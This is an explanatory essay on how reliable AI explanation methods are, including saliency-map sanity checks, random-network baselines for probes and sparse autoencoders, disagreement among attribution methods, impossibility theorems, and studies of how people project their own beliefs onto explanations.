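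A map that looks the same after randomization therefore gets its shapes from the image and its emphasis on edges from the architecture. The viewer supplies the idea that the network recognised a bird by its outline. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who read highlighted edges as the reason for a prediction risk confirmation bias. In the Bayes calculation for the chest X-ray, such a map would be equally likely to look right whether or not the model used the cloudy area, so the last fraction would be 1. A radiologist who was 50 percent confident that it did should stay at 50 percent, however convincing the map looks.

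In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of those labels. On a picture of a zero, Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer, although the digits' shapes were now unrelated to their labels.

### Objections to the check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the failures may come from the choice of original test images, most of which contained one object in the middle. A correct map for the trained network would highlight that object, and a random network's map may highlight it too because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The maps would then match even if the method were working perfectly.

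To get around this, they built tasks where they knew what the map should highlight. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Maps for a random network highlighted both halves, while maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed this test. Guided BackProp's maps therefore do depend on the weights, and Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling the method independent of the model. But this doesn't help a radiologist much, because someone looking at an ordinary image usually doesn't know whether a random network would have produced the same map.

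*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a useless method can get an excellent score. The score is higher the more a map changes after the model's weights are randomized, so a method that ignored the model and drew new random noise each time would do very well. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they score well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when layers are randomized. Randomizing from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fish, no later layer can, and the lake should stay dark on the map however the later layers are randomized. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in one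 such network, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so the model had not changed much and a faithful map shouldn't have either.

In a test that blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell, Guided BackProp did much better than the gradient methods that beat it on the randomization check. This is good evidence against using the check to rank methods, but weaker evidence against the original finding about Guided BackProp, whose maps stayed almost the same even when no learned layer was left.

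The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a model for medical images, compared the model's built-in explanation before and after full randomization. Cosine similarity, a common measure, was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the tenth of the image ranked most important overlapped with the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper explains that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps with no negative values.

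One remedy is to measure how similar the maps of unrelated networks are. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather-forecasting model by comparing several random networks with one another. Their maps resembled each other more than any of them resembled the trained model's map, so the explanation did depend on training. On the measure used in *Playing the network backward* (2026), two unrelated random networks differ by 0.94 to 0.97, so a score in that range already means nothing of the trained network is left, even though the scale goes up to 1.

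*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the check and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified (Guided BackProp does not) was sensitive to randomization. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, reasonably treats the check as necessary but not sufficient. A map that passes responds to the weights in some way, but it could still be wrong about what the model used.

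### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. They had tested so many spots in the brain that some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that tools for explaining AI have the same problem, and that researchers should routinely test them on random networks.

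They tried this with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read some property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from the activity of the language model BERT whether a film review is positive, researchers may conclude that BERT represents sentiment. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on every layer of BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, then computed

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

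If 7 of the 100 random networks matched the trained one, for example, $p$ would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Probes trained on each of BERT's layers predicted sentiment far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes trained on the random networks. Chance was therefore the wrong baseline. A random network still preserves some information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from that information that "terrible" is a bad sign. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did outperform the random ones by a larger margin. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers outperformed the random networks.

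The choice of baseline matters. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that shuffling a concept's values made a useless baseline because every smoothly varying concept passed easily. A random network is a harder and more informative baseline because it also computes many smooth functions.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for explaining language models. At each word, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number often helps represent several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally each entry, or feature, stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal terminology. Another language model usually writes a description of each feature,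 and researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Descriptions of the autoencoders' features often scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores fell to near chance.

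Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, even in the deeper layers. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The scores did not reflect this difference. "Active on the word 'court'" can accurately describe a feature in a random network, because that network also receives the word "court" as input. It would be a mistake to treat the description as a discovery about what the model learned. Heap and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score isn't evidence that they do.

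In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version, they filled its dictionary with random entries that could move only slightly during training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether editing features changes the model's behaviour as intended, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal ones.

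They also made artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could count how many the tool recovered. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while accounting for 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43 percent. So a tool can reproduce a model's activity well using a dictionary of features that is mostly wrong. I trust this experiment more than the scores on real language models, where nobody knows the true features, although real models may not be built from features in the way the artificial data was.

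### When methods disagree

Random baselines can show that an explanation reflects no learning. Méloux and colleagues call passing this test a low bar, and think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same model equally well. Users notice the conflict when they run more than one method.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a case where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan and another showed it counting against refusal.

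Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagreed, including LIME, a version of SHAP, and several based on gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, when LIME and SHAP scored the same large patches, they agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But for two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

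Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The plain gradient is like the weight of 0.5 in the credit model, and gradient × input is more like the SHAP value of −2, so they can have opposite signs and both be correct.

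The user still has to choose which explanation to rely on. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would use. In 86 percent of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations disagreed, they chose the study's version of SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option.

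A reader's beliefs can also affect which explanation they choose. The data scientist with the bankruptcy example said that the model could be trusted under the first explanation but not under the second. That is a sensible reaction to either explanation alone, but it is circular to choose an explanation because it makes sense and then treat it as evidence that the model makes sense. Having more methods to choose from makes this mistake easier. Suppose each of six methods had a 30 percent chance, independently of the others, of producing a sensible-looking explanation for a bad model. The chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$. Real methods aren't independent, so the true figure would be different, but the problem remains.

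*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so I don't think agreement should make anyone more confident in the explanations.

It seems more useful to test which method carries information about the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor of the model's outputs and scores its accuracy. As a baseline, it shuffles the explanation so that the effects keep their sizes but are matched to the wrong feature values. These shuffled versions predict worse than guessing the model's average output. SHAP scored best of four methods and LIME worst. This may be a good reason to prefer SHAP, at least for reconstructing the model's outputs, but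 most people who prefer it gave a different reason.

Better methods cannot remove all of the disagreement. Suppose, as before, that years in the job and years at the current address are almost the same for everyone. One training run may produce a model that relies on the job, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the address. A ranking of the two features can stay the same across both runs only if it is wrong for one of the models or does not place either feature above the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

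### What an attribution cannot tell you

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting what the model would do if a feature changed. People often use these methods to make such predictions. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

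It covers any method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group, as SHAP's do. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Developers often advertise these properties as strengths.

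A feature's attribution can satisfy completeness without showing whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the score. In an invented example, a credit model uses only income and gives a score of 40 to an applicant who earns £30,000. Everyone in the comparison group earns either £10,000 or £80,000, and their average score is 60. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 40 − 60 = −20. The model might give someone earning £31,000 a score of 42, so that earning slightly more would help, or 38, so that it would hurt. The attribution is −20 either way, because it depends only on the applicant's score and the scores of people with very different incomes.

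The proof generalises this. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution you like, it constructs a model that has both, by adjusting what the model does further away. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two claims, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it". *Specificity* is the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

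$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always accepting the first claim achieves 1 + 0. Reading the attribution cannot guarantee anything better.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first, which is nearly always true, is that some of the comparison group lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't. With a linear model, someone who knows both the applicant's income and the average can work out the direction of income's effect from the attribution.

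To test whether these methods also fail on ordinary models, not just worst-case ones, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several ordinary datasets and checked how the networks responded when one feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the responses about as well as random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test is slightly unfair because each question was about a single pixel, which few people want to know about. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, since people do use SHAP to ask about single features such as income.

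It is a mistake to read SHAP values as advice about what to change, though none of this makes them false. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, they recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. Anyone with access to the model can do this, and it answers the applicant's question.

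### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers often want a single score for whether a saliency map is right, and in medicine an expert's opinion is an obvious standard. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a well-known benchmark that compared saliency maps for chest X-rays with areas marked by radiologists. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that they tested seven methods on several types of network, and that Grad-CAM did best but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

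One common score is the hit rate. *MedicalPatchNet*, which uses the same collection of marked X-rays, defines it as the share of cases in which the map's most important point falls inside the area the expert marked. The hit rate is a good measure if a hospital wants the map to show a doctor where the disease is, but like any comparison with radiologists, it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

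Suppose a model detects pneumonia from the marker for a portable X-ray machine in the corner of the image. A perfectly faithful map would highlight the corner every time and have a hit rate of zero, even though it could show the hospital that the model relies on the marker. A method that ignored the model and always highlighted the lower left lung would be useless for this, but it would score higher on the benchmark because pneumonia is sometimes there.

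*FedXCrop* (2026) ran both kinds of test on a model that detects diseases in photographs of crops. SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. But when the researchers randomized the final part of the network, which turns visual features into a diagnosis, SmoothGrad's maps kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM's. Some similarity is expected because the earlier layers were still intact, and SmoothGrad's maps did change once those layers were randomized too. Still, SmoothGrad's maps depended less than Grad-CAM's on how the model had learned to diagnose disease, even though they agreed better with the experts about where the disease was.

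## How do a reader's beliefs combine with what an explanation shows?

Even when an explanation depends on what the model learned, its reader usually already has an opinion about the input. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph of a barn with a weathervane and asked whether an image classifier had labelled it "barn" or "flagpole". The classifier had chosen "flagpole", though the natural guess is "barn" because anyone can see that it is one.

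Guessing "barn" here is an example of belief projection, the tendency that the gap-filling argument relies on. Psychologists and economists have measured its strength, and one group has written a formula for how it combines with a saliency map.

### How strongly people project

The 2021 study had 631 participants, who each made 150 predictions like the one about the barn and got no feedback on them. The classifier had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 wrongly. Someone who knew every true label and projected completely would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its mistakes, scoring 33 percent overall. Participants who saw no explanation predicted 85 percent of the correct answers and 33 percent of the mistakes, which is closer to complete projection than to guessing or a good understanding of the classifier.

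The pattern was stronger when a photograph involved familiar things. Participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers for these photographs and worse at predicting its mistakes. Yang and colleagues treat this as further evidence of projection, but it would also happen if participants simply believed that the classifier was accurate. Someone with that belief picks the true label whenever they know it, which is more often for familiar things. With easy photographs, expecting the classifier to answer as you would leads to almost the same predictions as expecting it to be correct.

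To separate the two, researchers need questions with no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions with small sums at stake, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, they gave 27 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the chatbot chose.

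Participants also projected their own preferences. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens than another participant also predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. The effect also appeared in a problem that participants had not faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices, and these people projected about as much. People who used AI more often did not project noticeably less.

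GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might choose more as people expect. That would narrow the gap between the averages, but generous and selfish people would probably still make different predictions about the same chatbot. The experiment didn't involve explanations, so it only shows what people believe before they see one. Projection was also partial, since participants' predictions differed by about a third as much as their own choices did.

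### A formula for reading a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people read a saliency map by comparing it with maps they would have drawn themselves. A reader looking at the barn starts with a belief about which label the classifier chose. The reader then imagines which parts of the photograph they would mark to justify "barn" and which to justify "flagpole". The label whose imagined map looks more like the real one gains support.

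Bayes' rule combines the starting belief with this comparison:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $c$ is a label and $e$ is the map shown to the reader. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is how strongly the reader, before seeing any map, expects the classifier to choose $c$. The posterior, $P(c \mid e, x)$, is how strongly the reader expects this after seeing $e$. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how likely the reader would be to offer this map to explain $c$. The denominator sums over all available labels, $c'$, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

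The likelihood depends on how similar the two maps are:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c)\right)\right]$$

Here $e^P_c$ is the map the reader would have drawn for label $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is its similarity to the real map, from 0 to 1. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. It states that people's tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

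For similarity, Yang and colleagues use a standard measure called cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

The index $i$ runs over the pixels, and $e_i$ and $e^P_{c,i}$ are the importance of pixel $i$ in each map. The numerator is large when the same pixels have high importance in both maps, and the denominator adjusts for the total importance in each map.

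Suppose, with invented numbers, that every map marks 10 equal patches of the photograph and leaves the rest blank. The real map is mostly on the weathervane. It shares 3 patches with the map the reader would have drawn for "barn" and 7 with the one for "flagpole", so the similarities are $3/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.3$ and 0.7. The reader was 80 percent sure of "barn" at the start, and $\lambda$ is 5. Dividing the posterior for one label by the posterior for the other gives

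$$\frac{P(\text{barn} \mid e, x)}{P(\text{flagpole} \mid e, x)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times e^{5(0.3 - 0.7)} \approx 4 \times 0.135 \approx 0.54$$

which puts the belief in "barn" at about 0.35. The map has changed the reader's mind.

Only the difference between the similarities affects the result, as other cases show:

| Belief in "barn" before | Similarity to own "barn" map | Similarity to own "flagpole" map | Belief in "barn" after |
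|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

In the second row, a reader who started more confident in "barn" sees the same map and still expects "barn". In the fourth row, the map fits both labels equally well, so the reader's beliefs don't change.

The fourth row illustrates the gap-filling argument with numbers. Yang and colleagues apply the formula to labels, but it works equally well for features. The radiologist would draw the same map whether the model relied on the cloudy area or the scanner texture, so the similarities are equal and seeing the map leaves the radiologist's prior unchanged.

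However, under Bayes' rule with these likelihoods, the map should not make the radiologist any more confident. A reader who goes from 80 to 90 percent after seeing a map that fits both possibilities is not following the rule. Critics of saliency maps worry that people treat an ambiguous map as confirmation, which would be a further error on top of projection.

The reader projects their own judgment onto the model twice in the formula, in the prior and in the imagined maps. In the barn example, the reader reaches the right answer because the classifier relied on the weathervane, which the reader would also have marked for "flagpole." If the classifier had relied on a strip of sky that often appears behind flagpoles, the reader's imagined map would not have helped.

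The last row of the table looks like a weakness in the theory. A map that highlights an empty corner resembles neither imagined map, so according to the formula the reader should keep expecting "barn" with the same confidence. Many people would surely take a highlighted corner as a sign that something had gone wrong. The formula can't represent that reaction because it only compares the labels with each other.

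### Testing the formula

Yang and colleagues measured each part of the formula separately. They used 89 photographs, 30 that a standard classifier had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose between the true label and an alternative, which was the classifier's own answer when it was wrong. A control group of 41 people predicted the classifier's choices from the photographs alone, and their answers served as the prior. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps, and the researchers tested how well the formula predicted their answers. To produce the imagined maps, two further groups outlined important regions on blurred copies of the photographs, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives.

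The results supported all six hypotheses that the researchers had registered before collecting the data. Without maps, people expected the true label in 73 percent of trials, although the classifier had chosen it for only 34 percent of the photographs. With maps, people predicted 47 percent of the classifier's mistakes, up from 33 percent, and 83 percent of its correct answers, down from 86 percent. The maps helped with the mistakes, but 47 percent is still slightly below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map than without it.

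The formula's predictions for individual photographs correlated at 0.86 with people's answers. Yang and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis, and the figure probably makes the theory look better than it is. The control group's answers already show which photographs people do well or badly on, so a formula that ignored the maps would also correlate with the answers.

The formula's improvement over the prior is more informative. Yang and colleagues preregistered this comparison and found that the average squared error was 0.014 lower with the full formula than with the prior alone. The maps changed people's accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so the prior alone should have an average squared error of about $0.08^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.035$. The formula removes roughly 40 percent of that. Some of the remaining error must be chance, since only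 40 or so people judged each photograph in each condition. The theory therefore accounts for a good part of what people do with a map, but not nearly as much as a correlation of 0.86 suggests.

The details of the formula mattered too. Replacing cosine similarity with a pixel-by-pixel difference made the predictions slightly worse. Replacing the exponential with a curve that does not keep rising as maps become more alike made them about as inaccurate as predictions that ignored the maps.

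Two features of the design weaken the test. First, the formula describes one reader's beliefs, but the prior, the imagined maps and the final answers all came from different groups of people. The results therefore don't show that someone who would have drawn an unusual map also reads the real map in an unusual way. They would look much the same if people simply shared a rough idea of what barns and flagpoles look like. Second, when drawing for the true label, people only had to enclose the object, but for the alternative they had to enclose what they believed "the robot" had attended to. The theory depends on how the reader thinks the model would justify its answer, and only the second instruction elicits this.

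### Better predictions or more doubt?

The explanations in the 2021 study came from a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats explaining as choosing evidence for a simulated learner. To explain the label "flagpole", the method scores many sets of four training photographs, two of barns and two of flagpoles, by how likely the simulated learner would be to reach the classifier's answer after seeing only those four. Sets with a high probability count as helpful. To make a saliency map, the method covers the photograph with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each masked version. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier more confident in its label.

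People who received both helpful examples and maps predicted 44 percent of the classifier's mistakes, compared with 33 percent for people who received no explanation, but they predicted fewer of its correct answers (79 percent compared with 85). The maps caused the improvement on mistakes, while using helpful examples instead of random ones mainly improved predictions of correct answers. This is a problem for the method, because the simulated learner's probability was related to how well people did only when the classifier was right.

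Maps also weakened the effect of familiarity, so people were more likely to expect mistakes on photographs that they found easy themselves. Yang and colleagues conclude that maps help people consider that the classifier may process the image differently than they do. If so, explanations could help correct projection.

But perhaps the maps made people more doubtful of the classifier regardless of what the maps showed. Yang and colleagues estimate that a map multiplied the odds that someone would predict a mistake by about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong, and by about 1.75 when it was right. If people had been learning from the maps which answers were mistakes, the increase should have been larger when the classifier was wrong. General doubt also raised scores in this experiment because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Someone who predicted a mistake every time would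 have scored 67 percent, well above the 55 percent that people scored with full explanations.

The 2022 results are more encouraging. The same calculation gives about 1.8 when the classifier was wrong and 1.3 when it was right, so people did respond to what the maps showed. But whether maps improve predictions overall depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, and people behave as they did in 2021. They would correctly predict 80 percent of its answers without explanations and only 75 percent with them. A reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes might accept that drop, but the result is less impressive than the overall scores in the experiments.

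*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and finds a similar pattern. In tasks where people had to judge the AI, and not just the image, maps usually helped more when the AI was wrong. Some of the exceptions resemble the equal-similarity row in the table. For example, when a model often confused two similar species of fox, maps did not help people learn which one it would choose. Müller suggests that the maps in such studies looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions. However, maps did help people learn to predict the model's choice between two similar types of leaf. These results fit the theory well, although nobody in those studies measured which maps the participants would have drawn.

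### Why readers need some beliefs of their own

A reader with no opinions would have none to project onto an explanation, but also couldn't use it to spot the model's mistakes. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an alien who cannot read any human language. The alien sees that a model has sorted an article into "sports" and that the explanation highlights the word "basketball". From this the alien can learn that the model associates that string of symbols with that category, but it can't tell whether the association makes sense.

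Chen and colleagues prove that once a reader has seen a model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model adds no information about whether the prediction is true. Any improvement in the reader's judgment of the prediction has to come from something the reader knows about the task. For example, the reader of the barn map needs to know what barns look like to find it suspicious that the classifier focused on the weathervane.

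In one experiment, 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, using a prediction and an explanation that highlighted either age or education. For some participants, the researchers renamed these "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of the intuitions they could apply. These participants agreed with the predictions more often than the others. Participants who saw the real names agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions, such as the belief that education matters more than age.

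So people without relevant beliefs tend to defer to the model, and people with such beliefs tend to agree with it when the explanation fits what they believe. Agreeing for that reason is sensible if the beliefs are accurate and the explanation is faithful. But the researchers in this experiment made up the predictions and explanations, so a good fit was no evidence about any model, and people still responded to it.

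Belief projection is a problem when readers use their beliefs to describe what a model did, rather than to judge its answer. A reader needs to know about barns to judge that "a flagpole detector shouldn't be looking at a weathervane." But that knowledge is poor evidence for a claim about what the classifier did, such as "the classifier must have recognised the barn by its roof."

### Beyond everyday photographs

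Radiologists have stronger and better-founded beliefs about X-rays than most people have about terriers or flagpoles. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested how well seven radiology residents and a medical student could predict the diagnoses of a model that detects pneumothorax (air around the lung). The participants made their own diagnosis, saw examples and saliency maps, and then predicted the model's diagnosis. On average, their predictions were right in 6 of 8 cases.

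Participants' own diagnoses still influenced their predictions. When the model had found pneumothorax, participants who thought it more likely also gave higher predictions for the model, but there was no such relationship when the model had found none. In a later task, participants decided whether to certify the model for similar images, and their decisions mostly followed whether they agreed with its diagnosis.

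Eight people are too few to settle much, and there was no comparison group without explanations. The maps were also unusually informative. Each one showed the model's estimated probability of pneumothorax at every pixel, so a bright patch came close to showing the diagnosis. Doctors who can read the diagnosis off such a map might still project their own reasons onto a map that shows only which region influenced the model's output.

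People seem to reason differently about lists of weighted features. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked people to predict a model's answers from tables of data on subjects such as wine chemistry, chosen partly because most people know little about them. In interviews, participants who saw positive and negative scores roughly added them up. Those who saw unsigned scores, which show only the size of each feature's influence, used several strategies, such as recalling earlier cases with similar values. In a larger study with 335 people, between 22 and 35 percent of sessions with unsigned scores best matched a strategy that ignored the explanation. None of these strategies requires readers to imagine an explanation of their own. Perhaps people project less when they have few beliefs to project, or perhaps adding up numbers is easier than comparing maps.

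People with strong beliefs may also fail to weigh all the evidence, which Bayes' rule requires them to do. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that when an explanation contradicts a reader's strong belief about one feature, the reader focuses on that feature at the expense of the others. For example, a loan officer who is sure that long job tenure helps an applicant might fixate on a surprising score for tenure and barely look at income. The officer could then overestimate how much tenure affected the decision. Yang and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect because it compares whole maps and treats every pixel the same way.

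The photograph experiments also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Whenever the classifier was wrong, its wrong answer was one of the two options, so participants never had to think of "flagpole" for themselves. And they only had to predict the label, whereas a reviewer usually already has the model's answer and wants to know what it was based on.

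## What do people conclude that an explanation does not show?

To test whether people can tell what a model based its answer on, researchers need a model whose basis they already know. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks for this purpose. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to sort them by the picture or by the word. The captions were always correct for one network, while random words such as "rabbit" replaced some or all of them for the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

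Fifty people recruited online saw saliency maps for one of two networks. One network was trained with entirely correct captions, the other with entirely random ones. Participants looked at four photographs and their maps at a time, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network and how confident they felt. They identified the more important of the two 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were very confident about a similar share of their right and wrong answers.

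For cabs, people who saw maps for the network trained on correct captions wrongly thought the caption mattered more than the image. People who saw maps for the other network noticed no clear difference, although its captions had been random words and could not have helped it. The experiment used two saliency methods, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not.

These results don't show whether the maps or the readers were at fault. One of the methods was Integrated Gradients, whose maps can still show the object in an image when the network's weights are random. Printed letters have sharp edges, so a caption might stand out on a map whether or not the network used it. But in either case, the finding about confidence means that reviewers can't use their confidence to decide which of their readings to trust.

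Readers can misread even a faithful explanation. Some errors come from beliefs about the subject, such as that married people earn more. Others come from beliefs about the method, such as that the steepest curve on a chart belongs to the most important feature. Still others are errors of perception, as when a long word shaded red looks more important than a short word in the same shade. Most of the argument over heat maps has been about belief projection, which draws on beliefs about the subject. Recent experiments suggest that beliefs about the method cause at least as much trouble.

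### Questions an explanation cannot answer

The *explanatory scope* of an explanation is the set of questions about a model that it can answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when they have a question outside that scope. They interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card. Each looked at the case of Alex, who had requested a higher credit limit. A neural network gave the request a score of 31 out of 100, and Alex needed 50.

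The participants saw three explanations, one at a time: a list of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each ICE curve shows how the score for Alex's record changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation, and none contained the answers to all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants inferred an answer that the explanation did not support.

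| Question | SHAP values | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Can answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did a feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Can answer | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value of the feature raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Can answer |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | Can answer | Can answer |

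People generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When it lacked the information they wanted, they rarely said so and instead reasoned from an assumption about how the explanation worked. One participant concluded that on-time payment rate had influenced Alex's score the most, because its curve was the steepest. The seven people who ranked features from the counterfactual explanation assumed that a feature in the smallest set of changes must be important. All nine also assumed that the curves for Alex would hold for other applicants.

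Xuan and colleagues call these unsupported conclusions confabulation, meaning fluent claims that fill a gap in someone's knowledge without the person realising they are unfounded. They call the explanations "leaky", a term from software engineering for a tool that hides complicated details when its user turns out to need one of them. Explanations hide how a program produced them, and readers need to know this to tell which conclusions are safe.

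The sample was only nine people, and a question like "which three features had the biggest impact?" may have led some to name three out of politeness. But the participants also had to explain how they reached each answer, and they gave definite rules, such as looking for the steepest curve. Those rules are beliefs about the method, so they would lead to the same mistake with a chart about wine or weather, where the reader might have no opinion about the subject.

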